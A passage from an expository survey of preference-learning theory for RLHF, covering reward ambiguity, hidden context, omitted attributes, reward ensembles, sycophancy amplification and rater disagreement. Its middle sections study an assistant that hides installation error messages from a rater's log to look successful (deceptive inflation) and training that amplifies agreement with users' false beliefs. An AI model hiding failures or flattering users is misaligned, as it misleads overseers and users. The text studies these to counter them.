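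The proof divides the requests into groups that the model must treat almost alike, whatever it learns, and then applies a construction from voting theory. Suppose there are 100 strategies and ten equally large groups of requests, each ranking a different strategy first. A method that uses only rankings must give at least one of the ten top-ranked strategies a probability of 10% or less. Suppose the group that favours that strategy gets a value of 1 from it and 0 from every other strategy, while the other groups get about 0.01 from every strategy, with tiny differences determining their rankings. Always using that strategy would yield 0.109 on average, but the trained policy yields at most 0.019, nearly six times less.

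This is a worst case, so it doesn't show how much value is lost with ordinary preferences. Here too, noise can reveal the strength of preferences, but only if it has the right form. Zhao and colleagues consider raters who choose between two answers with probability proportional to each answer's value, so that an answer worth 2 beats an answer worth 1 two times in three. Doubling all the values for one request then changes none of the choice probabilities, so the data can't show which requests matter most. In this case, the possible shortfall grows in proportion to the number of strategies.

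The paper uses the argument to explain why RLHF worked better for following instructions than for reasoning. A model that reasons well often backtracks, stopping to recheck a step or try another route. Most of the backtracking by the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 on a set of test problems was unnecessary, but a model can't know in advance when it will need to recheck. Backtracking is therefore like strategy C, valuable across many problems but often worse than a direct answer on any one of them. Such cautious strategies matter less in instruction-following and safety training, so comparing single answers does less harm there.

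To test this, Zhao and colleagues took 50 questions and found two correct answers to each, one with backtracking and one without. Gemini 2.0 Pro, standing in for a human rater, preferred the direct answer in a substantial majority of cases. The test supports only half of the explanation. Because both answers were always correct, it left out the problems where backtracking corrects an answer that would otherwise be wrong, which are the ones where a rater would favour backtracking.

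### Asking for more than an order

A little information about strength of preference helps a lot. Zhao and colleagues cite a voting rule that keeps the shortfall within a constant factor if raters also answer some questions about how good an answer is. Raters could, for example, flag especially poor answers. The number of such questions grows only with the square of the logarithm of the number of strategies.

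Whitfill and Slocum (2025) reach a similar impossibility result in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*. They point out that comparing answers to the same request can't show whether correcting a fact in one answer is worth more than improving the style of an answer to a different request. They collected 25,000 judgements of how much people would pay for a better response, and adding these to training improved results on Arena-Hard, a chatbot benchmark. Money gives everyone a common unit, but richer people can offer more, so the amounts reflect income as well as strength of preference.

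Developers also don't need to know the strength of preferences if answers are simply good or bad. In *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards*, Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026) study a system that draws several answers and must pick a good one, as best-of-n does. Its training data show which of the sampled answers were acceptable. They prove that the system can learn from a finite amount of data exactly when its "alignment dimension" is finite. This dimension is the largest number of pairs of answers for which the possible rewards allow every combination of winners. If the rewards allow every combination on any number of pairs, seeing a thousand winners gives no information about the next one. The theorem assumes that the labels contain no errors and that the true reward is among those considered.

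### Hidden context and the Borda count

The voters can also be people. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term hidden context for anything that affects raters' choices but that the reward model doesn't see. The rater's identity is one example, and the instructions the rater was following are another. They prove that when all pairs come up equally often, a Bradley–Terry fit ranks answers by

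$$\text{BC}(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{b \in \mathcal{A}} P(a \text{ chosen over } b)$$

where 𝒜 is the set of answers. This is again the Borda count, now in the form of an answer's average chance of beating another.

Suppose that 60% of raters favour answer A by one unit and 40% favour B by five. If nobody errs, A gets 60% of the clicks and comes first. If each rater follows the Bradley–Terry model, A's share is

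$$0.6\,\sigma(1) + 0.4\,\sigma(-5) = 0.6 \times 0.731 + 0.4 \times 0.007 = 44\%$$

and B comes first. Average utility also favours B, by 0.4 × 5 − 0.6 × 1 = 1.4 units, although the reward model learns a gap of only 0.24.

The noise helped in this case because the 60% were often unsure and the 40% hardly ever were, but it doesn't always help. If the majority favoured A by three units instead of one, B would still have the higher average utility, by 0.2, but A would get 57% of the clicks. This is because people can't choose their favourite more than 100% of the time, however strongly they feel.

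A better fitting method can't solve this, because the same clicks can arise whether average utility favours A or B. A also gets 44% of the choices if 24% of raters favour A by five units and 76% favour B by one, and average utility then favours A. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that even when raters make no errors, no method can always recover the order of average utilities from unlimited anonymous comparisons. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to noisy raters, including those who follow the Bradley–Terry model. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) explains why the positive result for a single reward doesn't extend to raters with different utilities. Many choices by one person would reveal how strongly that person prefers one option to another, but each person may provide only one comparison, and nothing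 in the data shows which comparisons came from similar people.

The learned order of answers matches their average utility if hidden context shifts each answer's value independently and with the same spread, and the shifts follow an ordinary distribution such as the normal. These conditions would fit raters whose tastes vary at random, but not the users of a college-admissions chatbot that Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine. Most of those users are well off and prefer not to read about a grant for low-income students. The information mildly annoys them but matters a great deal to the few who need the grant.

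The Borda count also depends on which answers developers choose to compare. Shirali and colleagues give an example with two equally large groups of raters and three answers. One group values the answers at 6, 1 and 4, and the other at 3, 9 and 4, so the second answer has the highest average. Even with unlimited data, DPO ranks the second answer highest if the third makes up 2% of sampled answers, but ranks the first answer highest if the third makes up 4%.

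In another of their examples, some raters strongly favour long summaries, others strongly favour short ones, and the rest slightly prefer a medium length. DPO favours medium summaries, although long and short ones each have a higher average value. Because the Borda count ignores how strongly raters hold their preferences, it wrongly favours the compromise here. For the same reason, it wrongly rejected the compromise in the example with strategies A, B and C.

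Shirali and colleagues show that DPO can be approximately corrected if each comparison is paired with another by the same rater. If every group of raters judges every pair, a DPO-style loss can find the policy with the highest average utility, but only by discarding the pairs on which the groups disagree. To use those pairs, developers have to train a separate reward model for each group and average the models.

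Average utility is a debatable target. It assumes that one unit of utility means the same for everyone, which no comparison can establish. It also gives extreme preferences more influence, which Siththaranjan and colleagues warn could be dangerous, and people could gain influence by exaggerating. Under the Borda count, too, raters can sometimes get a result they like better by misreporting their preferences.

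### Rewards that omit something people value

So far, the reward has covered everything that matters to raters. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses a reward that covers only some of it. In the paper's model, a person cares about L attributes of the world and always prefers more of each, but the reward includes fewer than L of them. Resources are limited, so beyond some point, more of one attribute requires less of another.

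Their main example is a system that recommends content. Overall value is the sum of four attributes, which are advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Suppose the first two start at 1 and the last two at 7, for an overall value of 16. If the learned reward counts only revenue and engagement quality, the system shifts resources towards them. Overall value rises to 20, when all four attributes are at 5, and then falls to 14.1, less than at the start, when revenue and engagement quality reach 7.07 and the other two reach zero. The learned reward rises throughout, from 2 to 14.1.

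If optimisation settles at some final state, every omitted attribute reaches its minimum, because any resources left in it could be used to raise the reward. This need not be disastrous if the minimum is tolerable. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that losses become arbitrarily large if the omitted attributes can fall far enough and if, roughly speaking, changing the world too much in any direction is either impossible or undesirable. Under some technical assumptions, the second condition holds when each attribute adds less value for the resources it uses the more of it there is.

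The theorem describes a system that optimises without limit. A KL penalty stops optimisation earlier, possibly while the total is still rising. The theorem also assumes that the attributes compete. An assistant whose reward ignores postage will stop mentioning it if the space could go to praise, but not if mentioning it leaves the reward unchanged.

A reward can also include something it shouldn't. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) examines rewards that give some credit for a step towards a goal as well as for the goal. In its main example, reaching the goal brings a large reward, but the next opportunity comes only after a very long wait. If the learned reward also gives a twentieth as much for each moment at the intermediate step, the policy with the highest average reward stays at that step forever. If raters like clarifying questions because the answers lead to better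 advice, they could create the same problem in an assistant that can keep asking.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse two remedies for omitted attributes. If the system leaves unchanged everything the reward doesn't mention, any gain in reward is a real gain, but it is hard to protect attributes that nobody has listed. Alternatively, people can update the reward often, so that it always covers the attributes that currently matter most. This guarantees improvement if the system changes the world slowly between updates and doesn't waste resources. If it might waste resources, the only choice safe in the worst case is to switch it off at once.

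### Choosing when several rewards fit

Developers who can't collect better feedback need a rule for acting on the feedback they have. Suppose two rewards agree on every answer raters have compared but differ on three new answers to the question about ordering a year's worth of boxes.

| Answer | Reward 1 | Reward 2 | Average | Lowest | Largest shortfall from the best answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
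| Order the boxes now | 10 | −2 | 4 | −2 | 4 |
| Sell twenty treat boxes first | 3 | 2 | 2.5 | 2 | 7 |
| Decline to advise | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Ordinary training settles on one of the two rewards more or less by accident and optimises it. A worst-case rule takes both into account. Maximising the lowest reward leads to the answer that recommends selling twenty boxes first, while minimising the largest shortfall leads to the one that recommends ordering now, because selling first gives up seven points if reward 1 is correct.

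Lazzati and Metelli (2025) develop the worst-case approach in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. Their rule is

$$\min_{x}\ \max_{r \in \mathcal{R}}\ \mathcal{L}(r, x)$$

where 𝓡 is the set of rewards that fit all the feedback and 𝓛(r, x) is the loss from choosing x if r is the true reward. For choosing a policy, the loss is the shortfall from the best one. The result comes with a guarantee, since the actual loss can't exceed the worst case as long as 𝓡 contains the true reward. The size of the worst case also shows whether the feedback was informative enough for the task.

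A small simulation used six pieces of feedback to estimate how strongly a person preferred one policy to another. The rewards consistent with this feedback gave values from −0.62 to 1.02. Because that range includes both positive and negative values, the feedback did not settle which policy the person preferred. The rule chose the midpoint, 0.2, which could be wrong by at most 0.82, while an arbitrary reward from the set could have been wrong by up to 1.64. The true value was 0.39. The algorithm only makes estimates of this kind and does not choose a policy. It also treats each comparison as a firm constraint, so one misclick can exclude the true reward and void the guarantee on the maximum error.

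For language models, developers can't list every reward that fits. They can train several reward models on the same comparisons from different random starting points and be pessimistic where the models disagree. The score of an answer is then the lowest of the models' scores, or

$$\text{mean}_i\, r_i(y) - \lambda\, \text{sd}_i\, r_i(y)$$

where λ sets the degree of caution. In the table, this rule recommends ordering now if λ is below about 0.27 and selling twenty boxes first if it is above. Such an ensemble protects against answers that score well only because one model generalised badly. It multiplies the cost of scoring and rejects some good answers that happen to be unusual. It offers no protection where all the models make the same mistake, for example because all the raters liked flattery.

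The unknown zero point can also distort an ensemble's results, though it is harmless with a single reward. Adding ten points to every score under reward 2 would not change the predicted choices, but ordering now would then have the highest minimum score. Developers first have to give the models a common zero point, for instance by subtracting each model's score for a shared reference answer from its other scores. The shortfall rule avoids the problem because added constants cancel.

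Inverse reward design, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2017, was meant for rewards that people write by hand. It treats the written reward r̃ as evidence about the intended reward r:

$$P(r \mid \tilde r) \propto P(\tilde r \mid r)\,P(r)$$

The likelihood P(r̃ | r) is high if optimising the written reward r̃ in the training environment gives good results under the true reward r. The agent then acts cautiously, taking into account all the rewards that remain plausible. This protects against situations the designers didn't think of. If every training example concerned domestic sales, the written reward is weak evidence about customs rules, so the agent avoids relying on it there. The method needs a list of candidate rewards that includes one close to the true reward. Calculating the likelihood also takes a lot of computation, because it involves comparing r̃ with the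 other rewards the designers might have written. The method can also make an agent avoid new situations that are harmless.

Distributional preference learning, the method of Siththaranjan and colleagues, addresses disagreement caused by hidden context. The reward model gives each answer a range of possible scores instead of one. In the simplest version, the scores are normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation s, and the probability that raters choose a over b is

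$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_a - \mu_b}{\sqrt{s_a^2 + s_b^2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A cautious developer then ranks answers by a low quantile, such as the score that an answer has only a 1% chance of falling below.

They tested this on human comparisons in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, without telling the model which was which. An ordinary reward model preferred the harmful response for 25.1% of prompts designed to elicit one. A version that spreads probability over a fixed set of scores reduced this to 13.4% when it ranked responses by the 1% quantile of their scores. When the same model ranked them by average score, the rate was 32.1%, so the improvement came from using the low quantile. Agreement with raters about which harmless answer was more helpful fell slightly, from 68.2% for the ordinary model to 66.2% with the 1%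 quantile. These figures describe how reward models scored existing responses, not how a policy trained on them would behave. The estimated spread also depends on the assumed form of the distribution, because anonymous comparisons alone can't distinguish strong disagreement between raters from weak preference.

Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues (2024) argue in *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* that a separate range for each output doesn't show which raters prefer what. If raters are divided over each of two steps in a task, the ranges are the same whether both steps favour one group or each favours a different group. Their method instead keeps a set of complete reward functions or policies. It starts with random candidates, shuffles the comparisons and goes through them one at a time, discarding candidates that disagree with the rater's choice unless that would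 discard all of them. The survivor joins the next generation, and the process repeats with new shuffles and small random changes to the candidates. Because different shuffles put different raters' choices first, the final set can serve several groups without labels identifying them.

This protects minorities whose preferences a single reward would average away, but it doesn't choose a policy. In the table, it would keep the first two answers and drop the third, which is worse than the second under both rewards. Someone would still have to decide between ordering now and waiting. The method is guaranteed to keep the best policy for each group only if the feedback has no noise. A misclick looks like the preference of a very small group, so the method may keep a candidate only because it agrees with a mistake.

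## Theory: raters who share a bias or see only part of the behaviour

The dog-treat seller now tells the assistant that every box will make a profit, which is false because of postage. Some answers agree and others correct the mistake. If 60% of raters prefer agreement, the wrong answer wins 60% of the time with a single vote, 79% with a majority of 15 votes, and 98% with a majority of 101. More votes measure raters' preferences more accurately, which helps with random errors but not with a shared bias.

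As with the first dog-treat question, training then enlarges the bias. A 60:40 split gives agreement a reward lead of log 1.5, or 0.41 points. If the starting model agrees 30% of the time and β is 0.1, the optimal policy's odds of agreeing are

$$\frac{0.3}{0.7}\times\left(\frac{0.6}{0.4}\right)^{1/0.1} = 0.43 \times 1.5^{10} \approx 25$$

so it agrees about 96% of the time, although the raters were not far from evenly divided.

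Corrections for random error make the problem worse here. If 30% of the clicks flip at random, 54% of all clicks then favour agreement, and at β = 0.1 the policy agrees 68% of the time. A method such as robust DPO corrects for the flips and recovers the 60:40 split in favour of agreement that raters intended, so the policy goes back to agreeing 96% of the time.

### When training amplifies a behaviour

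Real answers don't fall into two types with one score each. Shapira and colleagues derive a formula for the general case. Let g(y) measure some behaviour in an answer y, for instance 1 if it endorses the user's false belief and 0 if it doesn't. In the formula for the optimal policy, Z is the starting model's average of e^(r/β). The policy's average of g is therefore the starting model's average of g times e^(r/β), divided by Z. Subtracting the starting model's average of g leaves a covariance:

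$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[g] = \frac{1}{Z}\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left(g,\; e^{r/\beta}\right)$$

Training increases a behaviour exactly when, among the starting model's own answers, the behaviour goes together with a high exponentiated reward. If g is either 0 or 1, the change equals

$$\frac{p(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{Z}$$

where p is how often the starting model shows the behaviour, and m₁ and m₀ are the averages of e^(r/β) over answers with and without it. In the seller's case, with the correcting answers' reward set to zero, m₁ is 57.7, m₀ is 1 and Z is 18. The change is 0.21 × 56.7 / 18, or 66 percentage points, which takes agreement from 30% to 96%.

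When the starting model hardly ever agrees with false beliefs, mild optimisation amplifies that agreement very little, because the factor p(1−p) is close to zero. Shapira and colleagues argue that this effectively prevents amplification, but stronger optimisation can still cause it. At β = 0.1, the same raters would raise a model's rate of agreement from 1% to 37%.

Under mild optimisation, e^(r/β) is approximately 1 + r/β, and the formula becomes simpler:

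$$\text{change} \approx \frac{p(1-p)}{\beta}\left(\bar r_{\text{agree}} - \bar r_{\text{correct}}\right)$$

The direction then depends only on which group of answers has the higher average reward, which developers can measure before training. As β shrinks, the direction depends more on the highest-scoring answers in each group and less on the averages, so it can reverse.

Best-of-n has a similar formula. If U(y) is the share of the starting model's answers that score no higher than y, and ties are negligible, the change is

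$$n\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left(g,\; U^{\,n-1}\right)$$

Only the ranking of answers matters here, so how strongly the raters are biased doesn't affect the result. If every agreeing answer outscores every correcting one, choosing the highest-scoring of nine answers raises the rate of agreement from 30% to 96%, whether raters were split 60:40 or 99:1.

### How the raters' leaning enters the reward

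Raters can favour agreement on some pairs and correction on others. Only pairs that contain one answer of each kind say anything about the reward gap between the two groups. Shapira and colleagues summarise the bias on such mixed pairs by an average of log-odds:

$$B = \mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{P(\text{agreeing answer chosen})}{P(\text{correcting answer chosen})}\right]$$

They prove that if raters follow the Bradley–Terry model and data are unlimited, B equals the gap between the groups' average rewards. Mild training therefore increases agreement if B is positive and reduces it if B is negative.

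Because B averages log-odds, a few lopsided losses can outweigh many narrow wins. For example, if nine in ten agreeing answers are encouraging and beat corrections 60% of the time, while the tenth is reckless and loses 999 times in 1,000, then B is −0.33, even though agreement wins most comparisons. At β = 10, agreement falls from 30% to 29.7%, as expected from the sign of B. At β = 0.1, the policy drops the reckless answers but keeps the encouraging ones, and agreement rises to 96%, although a developer who checked only the average rewards would have expected an improvement.

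Raters who don't quite follow the Bradley–Terry model loosen the link between B and the reward. If the fitted choice probabilities are off by e on average, and all the true and fitted probabilities on mixed pairs lie between δ and 1 − δ, the reward gap is at least

$$B - \frac{e}{\delta(1-\delta)}$$

If probabilities lie between 10% and 90%, a uniform 60:40 leaning guarantees a positive gap as long as the average misfit is below about 3.6 percentage points.

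The mathematics doesn't explain why raters lean towards agreement. Shapira and colleagues suggest that supportive answers feel kinder, and that a rater who shares the user's mistake will think an answer that repeats it is correct. The second reason should matter most when the user also judges the answers. Shapira and colleagues therefore conjecture that feedback from users makes models more sycophantic than feedback from separate annotators. OpenAI attributed a sycophantic GPT-4o update in 2025 to too much weight on short-term preference signals, which is compatible with this conjecture but doesn't test it.

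### How often reward models favour a false belief

To test whether such gaps occur in practice, Shapira and colleagues took trivia and other factual questions and added a user's mistaken view. One prompt asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and adds "I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure." In other prompts, the user challenges the model's first answer by asking whether it is sure. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers when told to support the user and 64 when told to be accurate. Three public reward models, with about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters, then scored the answers.

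Answers that agreed with the user had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. This share was similar for all three reward models and slightly higher when the user challenged the first answer. The reward favoured correction on most prompts, so training on it should make the policy more accurate there. An average over all prompts could hide that training pushes the policy towards agreement on the others.

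In a second experiment, a different model answered the same prompts with best-of-n selection. As n grew, agreement rose on the prompts where the reward gap favoured agreement and fell on the others, as the theory predicts. The same reward model measured the gap and picked the answers, so this result mainly confirms that the gap carries over from one model's answers to another's. The answering model was also more sycophantic after RLHF than before it.

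The 30–40% figure is less certain than the direction of the effect. The two sets of answers came from different instructions, so they probably differ in tone and confidence as well as in agreement. The experiment also didn't control for length or sentiment, and reward models of up to 7 billion parameters may miss errors that a larger one would catch. The theory assumes unlimited comparisons and a policy that reaches the exact optimum, whereas real training stops short of it.

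### Subtracting a penalty for agreement

If developers can't remove the bias from the clicks, they can adjust the reward. Shapira and colleagues look for the policy closest to the ordinary RLHF optimum, in KL divergence, that agrees with false beliefs no more often than the starting model did. They prove that there is exactly one, and that training finds it if the reward of every agreeing answer to such a request is reduced by

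$$\lambda = \max\left\{0,\; \beta \log\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}$$

For the seller's request, λ is 0.1 × log 57.7 = 0.41. This equals the lead that the raters gave to agreement, and the policy goes back to agreeing 30% of the time. Within each group, answers keep the relative probabilities they had after RLHF, so a clear correction keeps its advantage over a muddled one.

The penalty stops training from adding sycophancy but doesn't remove what the starting model already had. Finding a separate λ for every request would take too much computation, so the practical version uses one value for all requests and keeps agreement down only on average. Shapira and colleagues didn't train a model with their penalty. They cite experiments by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward reduced sycophancy under best-of-n.

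The harder requirement is detecting when the model agrees with a user who is wrong. Agreement may be implicit in what an answer leaves out, and optimising a policy against a detector will lead it to answers that the detector misses. The developer also has to know when the user is wrong, because penalising agreement with true beliefs would teach the model to contradict people. Trivia questions come with an answer key, but for the seller's plan someone would have to work out the postage. A developer who can do that kind of checking for every request has much less need of the raters' opinion.

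### Raters who judge by what they can see

Even raters with no weakness for flattery can mislead training if they don't see everything the assistant did. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses an assistant that installs software while the rater reads only a log. The assistant can redirect error messages so that they never reach the log.

In a simplified version, a successful installation is worth 1 and a failed one −1. A rater who sees a clean log thinks the installation is 80% likely to have succeeded, so they value it at 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. A rater who sees an error message values the installation at −1. Hiding the message therefore raises the learned reward of a failed installation by 1.6, even though it still failed. At β = 0.1, this multiplies the odds of hiding the message by e¹⁶, or nearly nine million.

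In the general model, s is everything that happened, o is the part the rater observed, and G(s) is the true total reward, or return. The rater has a belief B(s | o) about what happened, given the observation, and follows the Bradley–Terry model using expected returns:

$$P(o \text{ chosen over } o') = \sigma\!\left(\mathbb{E}_{s \sim B(\cdot \mid o)}[G(s)] - \mathbb{E}_{s \sim B(\cdot \mid o')}[G(s)]\right)$$

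Standard RLHF treats these choices as judgements of what really happened. With unlimited data, and if each course of events always produces the same observation, it learns

$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim B(\cdot \mid o(s))}[G(s')]$$

up to a constant. This is how good the behaviour looks to the rater, and the policy learns to maximise it. Lang and colleagues show that the same happens with DPO.

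They distinguish two ways the resulting policy can go wrong, both relative to the truly best policy. In deceptive inflation, the rater overestimates the policy's behaviour by more on average than the best policy's, and the policy looks better than the best one. In overjustification, the rater underestimates the behaviour by less, but the true return is lower because the policy has given up something of value to make a good impression. Deceptive inflation is defined by the rater's false beliefs and does not require the model to intend to deceive.

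If no policy is best under both RLHF and the true objective, the policy that RLHF picks must have a larger average overestimate than the truly best policy, a smaller average underestimate, or both. A policy's apparent value is its true value plus the average overestimate minus the average underestimate. The RLHF policy has a higher apparent value than the truly best policy but a lower true value, so its overestimate minus its underestimate must be larger.

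### Too trusting and too suspicious

A rater can't avoid this choice by becoming more suspicious, as the paper's example shows. The assistant has to install graphics drivers and then, if it is worth trying, a further package called CUDA. Installing the drivers scores 1, and installing CUDA scores another 10. A failed attempt loses 5, or 6 if the assistant hides it. If only the drivers appear in the log, the rater can't tell whether the assistant stopped there or hid a failed attempt.

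| Assistant's plan | True value (CUDA works 50% of the time) | Apparent value if the rater is 50% sure of a hidden failure | True value (CUDA works 10% of the time) | Apparent value if the rater is 90% sure of a hidden failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Install the drivers and stop | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Try CUDA and show any error | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Try CUDA and hide any error | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

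When CUDA installs successfully half the time, the best plan is to try installing it and leave any errors visible. But hiding errors looks better to the rater, unless the rater is more than 83% sure that a silent log means a hidden failure. When CUDA installs successfully only one time in ten, the best plan is to stop after installing the drivers. A rater who is 90% sure that a silent log means a hidden failure would rate that plan badly, so the assistant attempts an installation that will probably fail, only to show that it isn't hiding anything. A milder form of this overjustification is writing a long, unwanted log to prove that the work was done.

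These results depend on the rater's belief staying fixed. Lang and colleagues show that if the rater knew exactly how the policy behaved and reasoned perfectly about it, the apparent value would equal the true value. Raters who repeatedly discover hidden failures should stop trusting clean logs. But in the usual procedure they judge outputs from an earlier model, and the policy then trains on those judgements with no further ratings. Trust that was justified for the earlier model may therefore no longer be justified after training.

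If anything, the other assumptions overstate the rater's ability, since the rater weighs every possibility correctly and makes only Bradley–Terry errors. The theorem doesn't show how large the loss is or how often a real starting model would hide an error. Experiments in which trained models misled human evaluators are better evidence on those points.

### When developers know what the rater believes

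RLHF fails partly because it uses the wrong model of the rater. If developers knew the belief B, they could fit a return function to the rater's expectations instead of assuming that each choice reflects what actually happened. Several return functions can still fit the same expectations. In the simplified example, the clean log's expected return of 0.6 fits a success worth 1 and a hidden failure worth −1, but it also fits a success worth 0.5 and a hidden failure worth 1, since 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.6. A policy trained on the second pair of values would learn to fail.

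Lang and colleagues prove that this is the only ambiguity left, apart from the usual constant. Two return functions fit the same choices exactly when the difference between them has the same average, under the rater's belief, for every observation. Each must also be a sum of rewards for individual situations, which can remove the ambiguity. If raters sometimes see proof of a success and value it at 1, the hidden failure in the example must be worth −1. When no ambiguity remains, a small error in the assumed belief causes only a small error in the return. If the rater sees everything, the theorem reduces to Skalse and colleagues' result that comparisons determine the return.

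Lang and colleagues tested the remedy with a simulated rater on four small cases, two about installing CUDA and two about a similar task with optional long logs. The learner received the rater's exact choice probabilities and beliefs. Standard RLHF found the best policy in none of the cases, and the corrected version found it in three. In the fourth, the corrected version's policy still hid errors, because several possible returns were consistent with the rater's choices. The theory predicted the same ambiguity in one of the three successful cases, and Lang and colleagues attributed that success to luck.

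The test shows that the correction can work when its input is perfect, but real beliefs differ from person to person, and nobody forms a belief about every detail of what a software agent did. Lang and colleagues suggest modelling only what raters expect about the things that matter to them. Developers could also avoid modelling beliefs by having some cases fully inspected, or by letting raters question the assistant about what they can't see, though questioning helps only if the assistant answers truthfully.

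### Knowing where feedback is unreliable

Inspecting only some cases works best if developers know which ones to inspect. Gaikwad (2025), in *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, studies feedback that is biased on a fraction α of requests. The analysis compares two possible worlds that differ only in which answers to those requests are better. In one world, a click favours the better answer with probability ½ + b, and in the other with probability ½ − b. Choosing the wrong world's policy costs γ. After n requests, the paper's lower bound on the shortfall in the worse of the two worlds is

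$$\frac{\gamma}{4}\,e^{-n\alpha\kappa}, \qquad \kappa = 4b\,\operatorname{artanh}(2b)$$

With bias on 5% of requests and b = 0.1, the bound halves about every 170 requests. Taken at face value, this means that more data can make up for the bias, much as it can for random error.

Gaikwad's definition of the two worlds leads to a worse result than that. Suppose that the affected requests are business plans like the seller's and that 60% of clicks go to the agreeing answer. The better answer then gets 60% of clicks in the first world, where agreement is right, and 40% in the second, where it is wrong. Because the clicks are the same in both worlds, collecting more of them can't reveal which world we are in. If the stakes are equal, any policy trained on clicks alone falls short by at least γ/2 in one of the worlds. The bound shrinks only because its proof assumes that clicks favour different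 answers in the two worlds.

Gaikwad argues that a "calibration oracle", which flags the requests where feedback is biased, overcomes the problem. With it, a learner can bring the shortfall below η by drawing about

$$\frac{1}{2\alpha b^2}\log\frac{\gamma}{\eta}$$

requests and taking a majority vote on the flagged ones. To cut the shortfall to 1% of γ in the example takes about 4,600 requests, of which only the 230 flagged ones need a click. This saves on labelling, but the number of requests depends on α and b in the same way as in the lower bound, so the paper doesn't prove that the oracle reduces it. More importantly, the vote works only if developers know which way the clicks lean in each world. In the seller's case, the flag would tell them that raters are unreliable about business plans without telling them whether to follow the majority or reverse it.

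A flag becomes useful when developers can combine it with better feedback. In this construction the bias runs the same way on every flagged request, so one trustworthy label would show which way it runs. Real biases vary more, and finding them is harder than querying an oracle. One of Gaikwad's proposals is to train two preference models on separate data and flag requests where they disagree. Like an ensemble of reward models, this misses any bias that all raters share. Another proposal is to compare the model's predictions with a separately checked sample, which can reveal a shared bias if the checkers don't have it too.

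Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, show how to use such a sample when most labels come from an AI judge and only a few from people. On the pairs that people labelled, they compute the DPO loss with the AI's labels and again with the human ones. The difference estimates how much the AI's bias changes the loss, and they subtract it from the loss on the large dataset. If the two sets of answers came from different models, they adjust for that with weights. On sentiment, summarisation and dialogue tasks, the results came close to those of training on human labels alone.

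The idea would work equally well with ordinary raters in place of the AI judge and accountants in place of the people. If raters choose agreement 60% of the time and accountants choose it 20% of the time on the same 500 pairs, the correction moves the estimate by 40 percentage points. The 500 pairs limit the correction's accuracy, however many clicks the large dataset holds. Xia and colleagues' version treats human labels as the truth, so any bias people share stays in the policy.

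### How much of what people want reaches the click

A last limit applies even to feedback with no particular lean. Cao (2025), in *The Alignment Bottleneck*, treats the rater as a channel with two stages. What the person wants first becomes a judgement, which loses some information, and the judgement then becomes a click or a comment, which loses more. The amount that gets through can't exceed the capacity C of the narrower stage. If there are M equally likely things the person might want, and acting on the wrong one costs at least L, the average loss is at least

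$$L\left(1 - \frac{C + \log 2}{\log M}\right)$$

or zero if that is negative. In the earlier search among 1,000 levels of bluntness, log M is 9.97 bits, so if only five bits get through, the loss is at least 40% of L. The number of labels doesn't appear in the formula, and Cao concludes that adding labels alone can't overcome the limit.

That conclusion needs careful reading, because ten error-free comparisons were enough in that search. The bound treats all the feedback about one target as a single signal of limited capacity. Further questions about the same target can raise that capacity if each one leads the person to form a new judgement, but not if the person keeps rewording the same one. Cao also suggests that training beyond the channel's capacity fits the rater's quirks and so produces sycophancy, but the lower bound doesn't establish this.

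To apply the bound, developers would need to know how many distinct things people might want and how much of that information their judgements retain. Both are hard to measure for open-ended advice. The distinction between the two stages is more useful in practice. If a rater skimmed the seller's plan and missed the postage, their feedback will still omit it even if they write a paragraph instead of clicking, or answer ten more questions about tone. Giving the rater a calculator and twenty minutes improves the judgement itself.

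## Audits of preference datasets: what rater disagreement consists of

A single click doesn't show whether the rater made a mistake, was swayed by praise, as many people are, or held a considered view. Researchers auditing a preference dataset can therefore only check how often a choice differs from another judgement of the same pair. That judgement may come from a second rater, the same rater on another day, or a reference treated as the truth. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) attributes such differences to the data, the task or the annotator, and separates random variation from systematic variation, which a model could learn.

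### How often raters disagree

Most large public datasets can't be audited this way because they have one rater per item or publish only a combined label (Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank, 2025, *Position: From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*). MultiPref and HelpSteer2, with about 10,000 and 12,000 pairs, are exceptions. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024, *Diverging Preferences*) obtained the individual judgements for both. They counted a pair as divided if raters preferred different answers and at least one had more than a slight preference. HelpSteer2's first public release left out the pairs with the most disagreement, which made the raters look more united than they were.

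*Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025) collected new judgements on 720 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's 2022 dataset. The raters were 33 students on a graduate computer science course. Two of them judged each pair, and both did so twice, once by choosing between the answers and once by scoring each answer from 1 to 5.

| Dataset | Judgements compared | Pairs with opposite choices | Weighted kappa |
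|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | Four raters | 39% | 0.27 |
| HelpSteer2 | Three to five raters | 24% | 0.39 |
| HH-RLHF sample | Two raters, choosing | 19% | 0.40 |
| HH-RLHF sample | Two raters, scoring | 14% | 0.38 |
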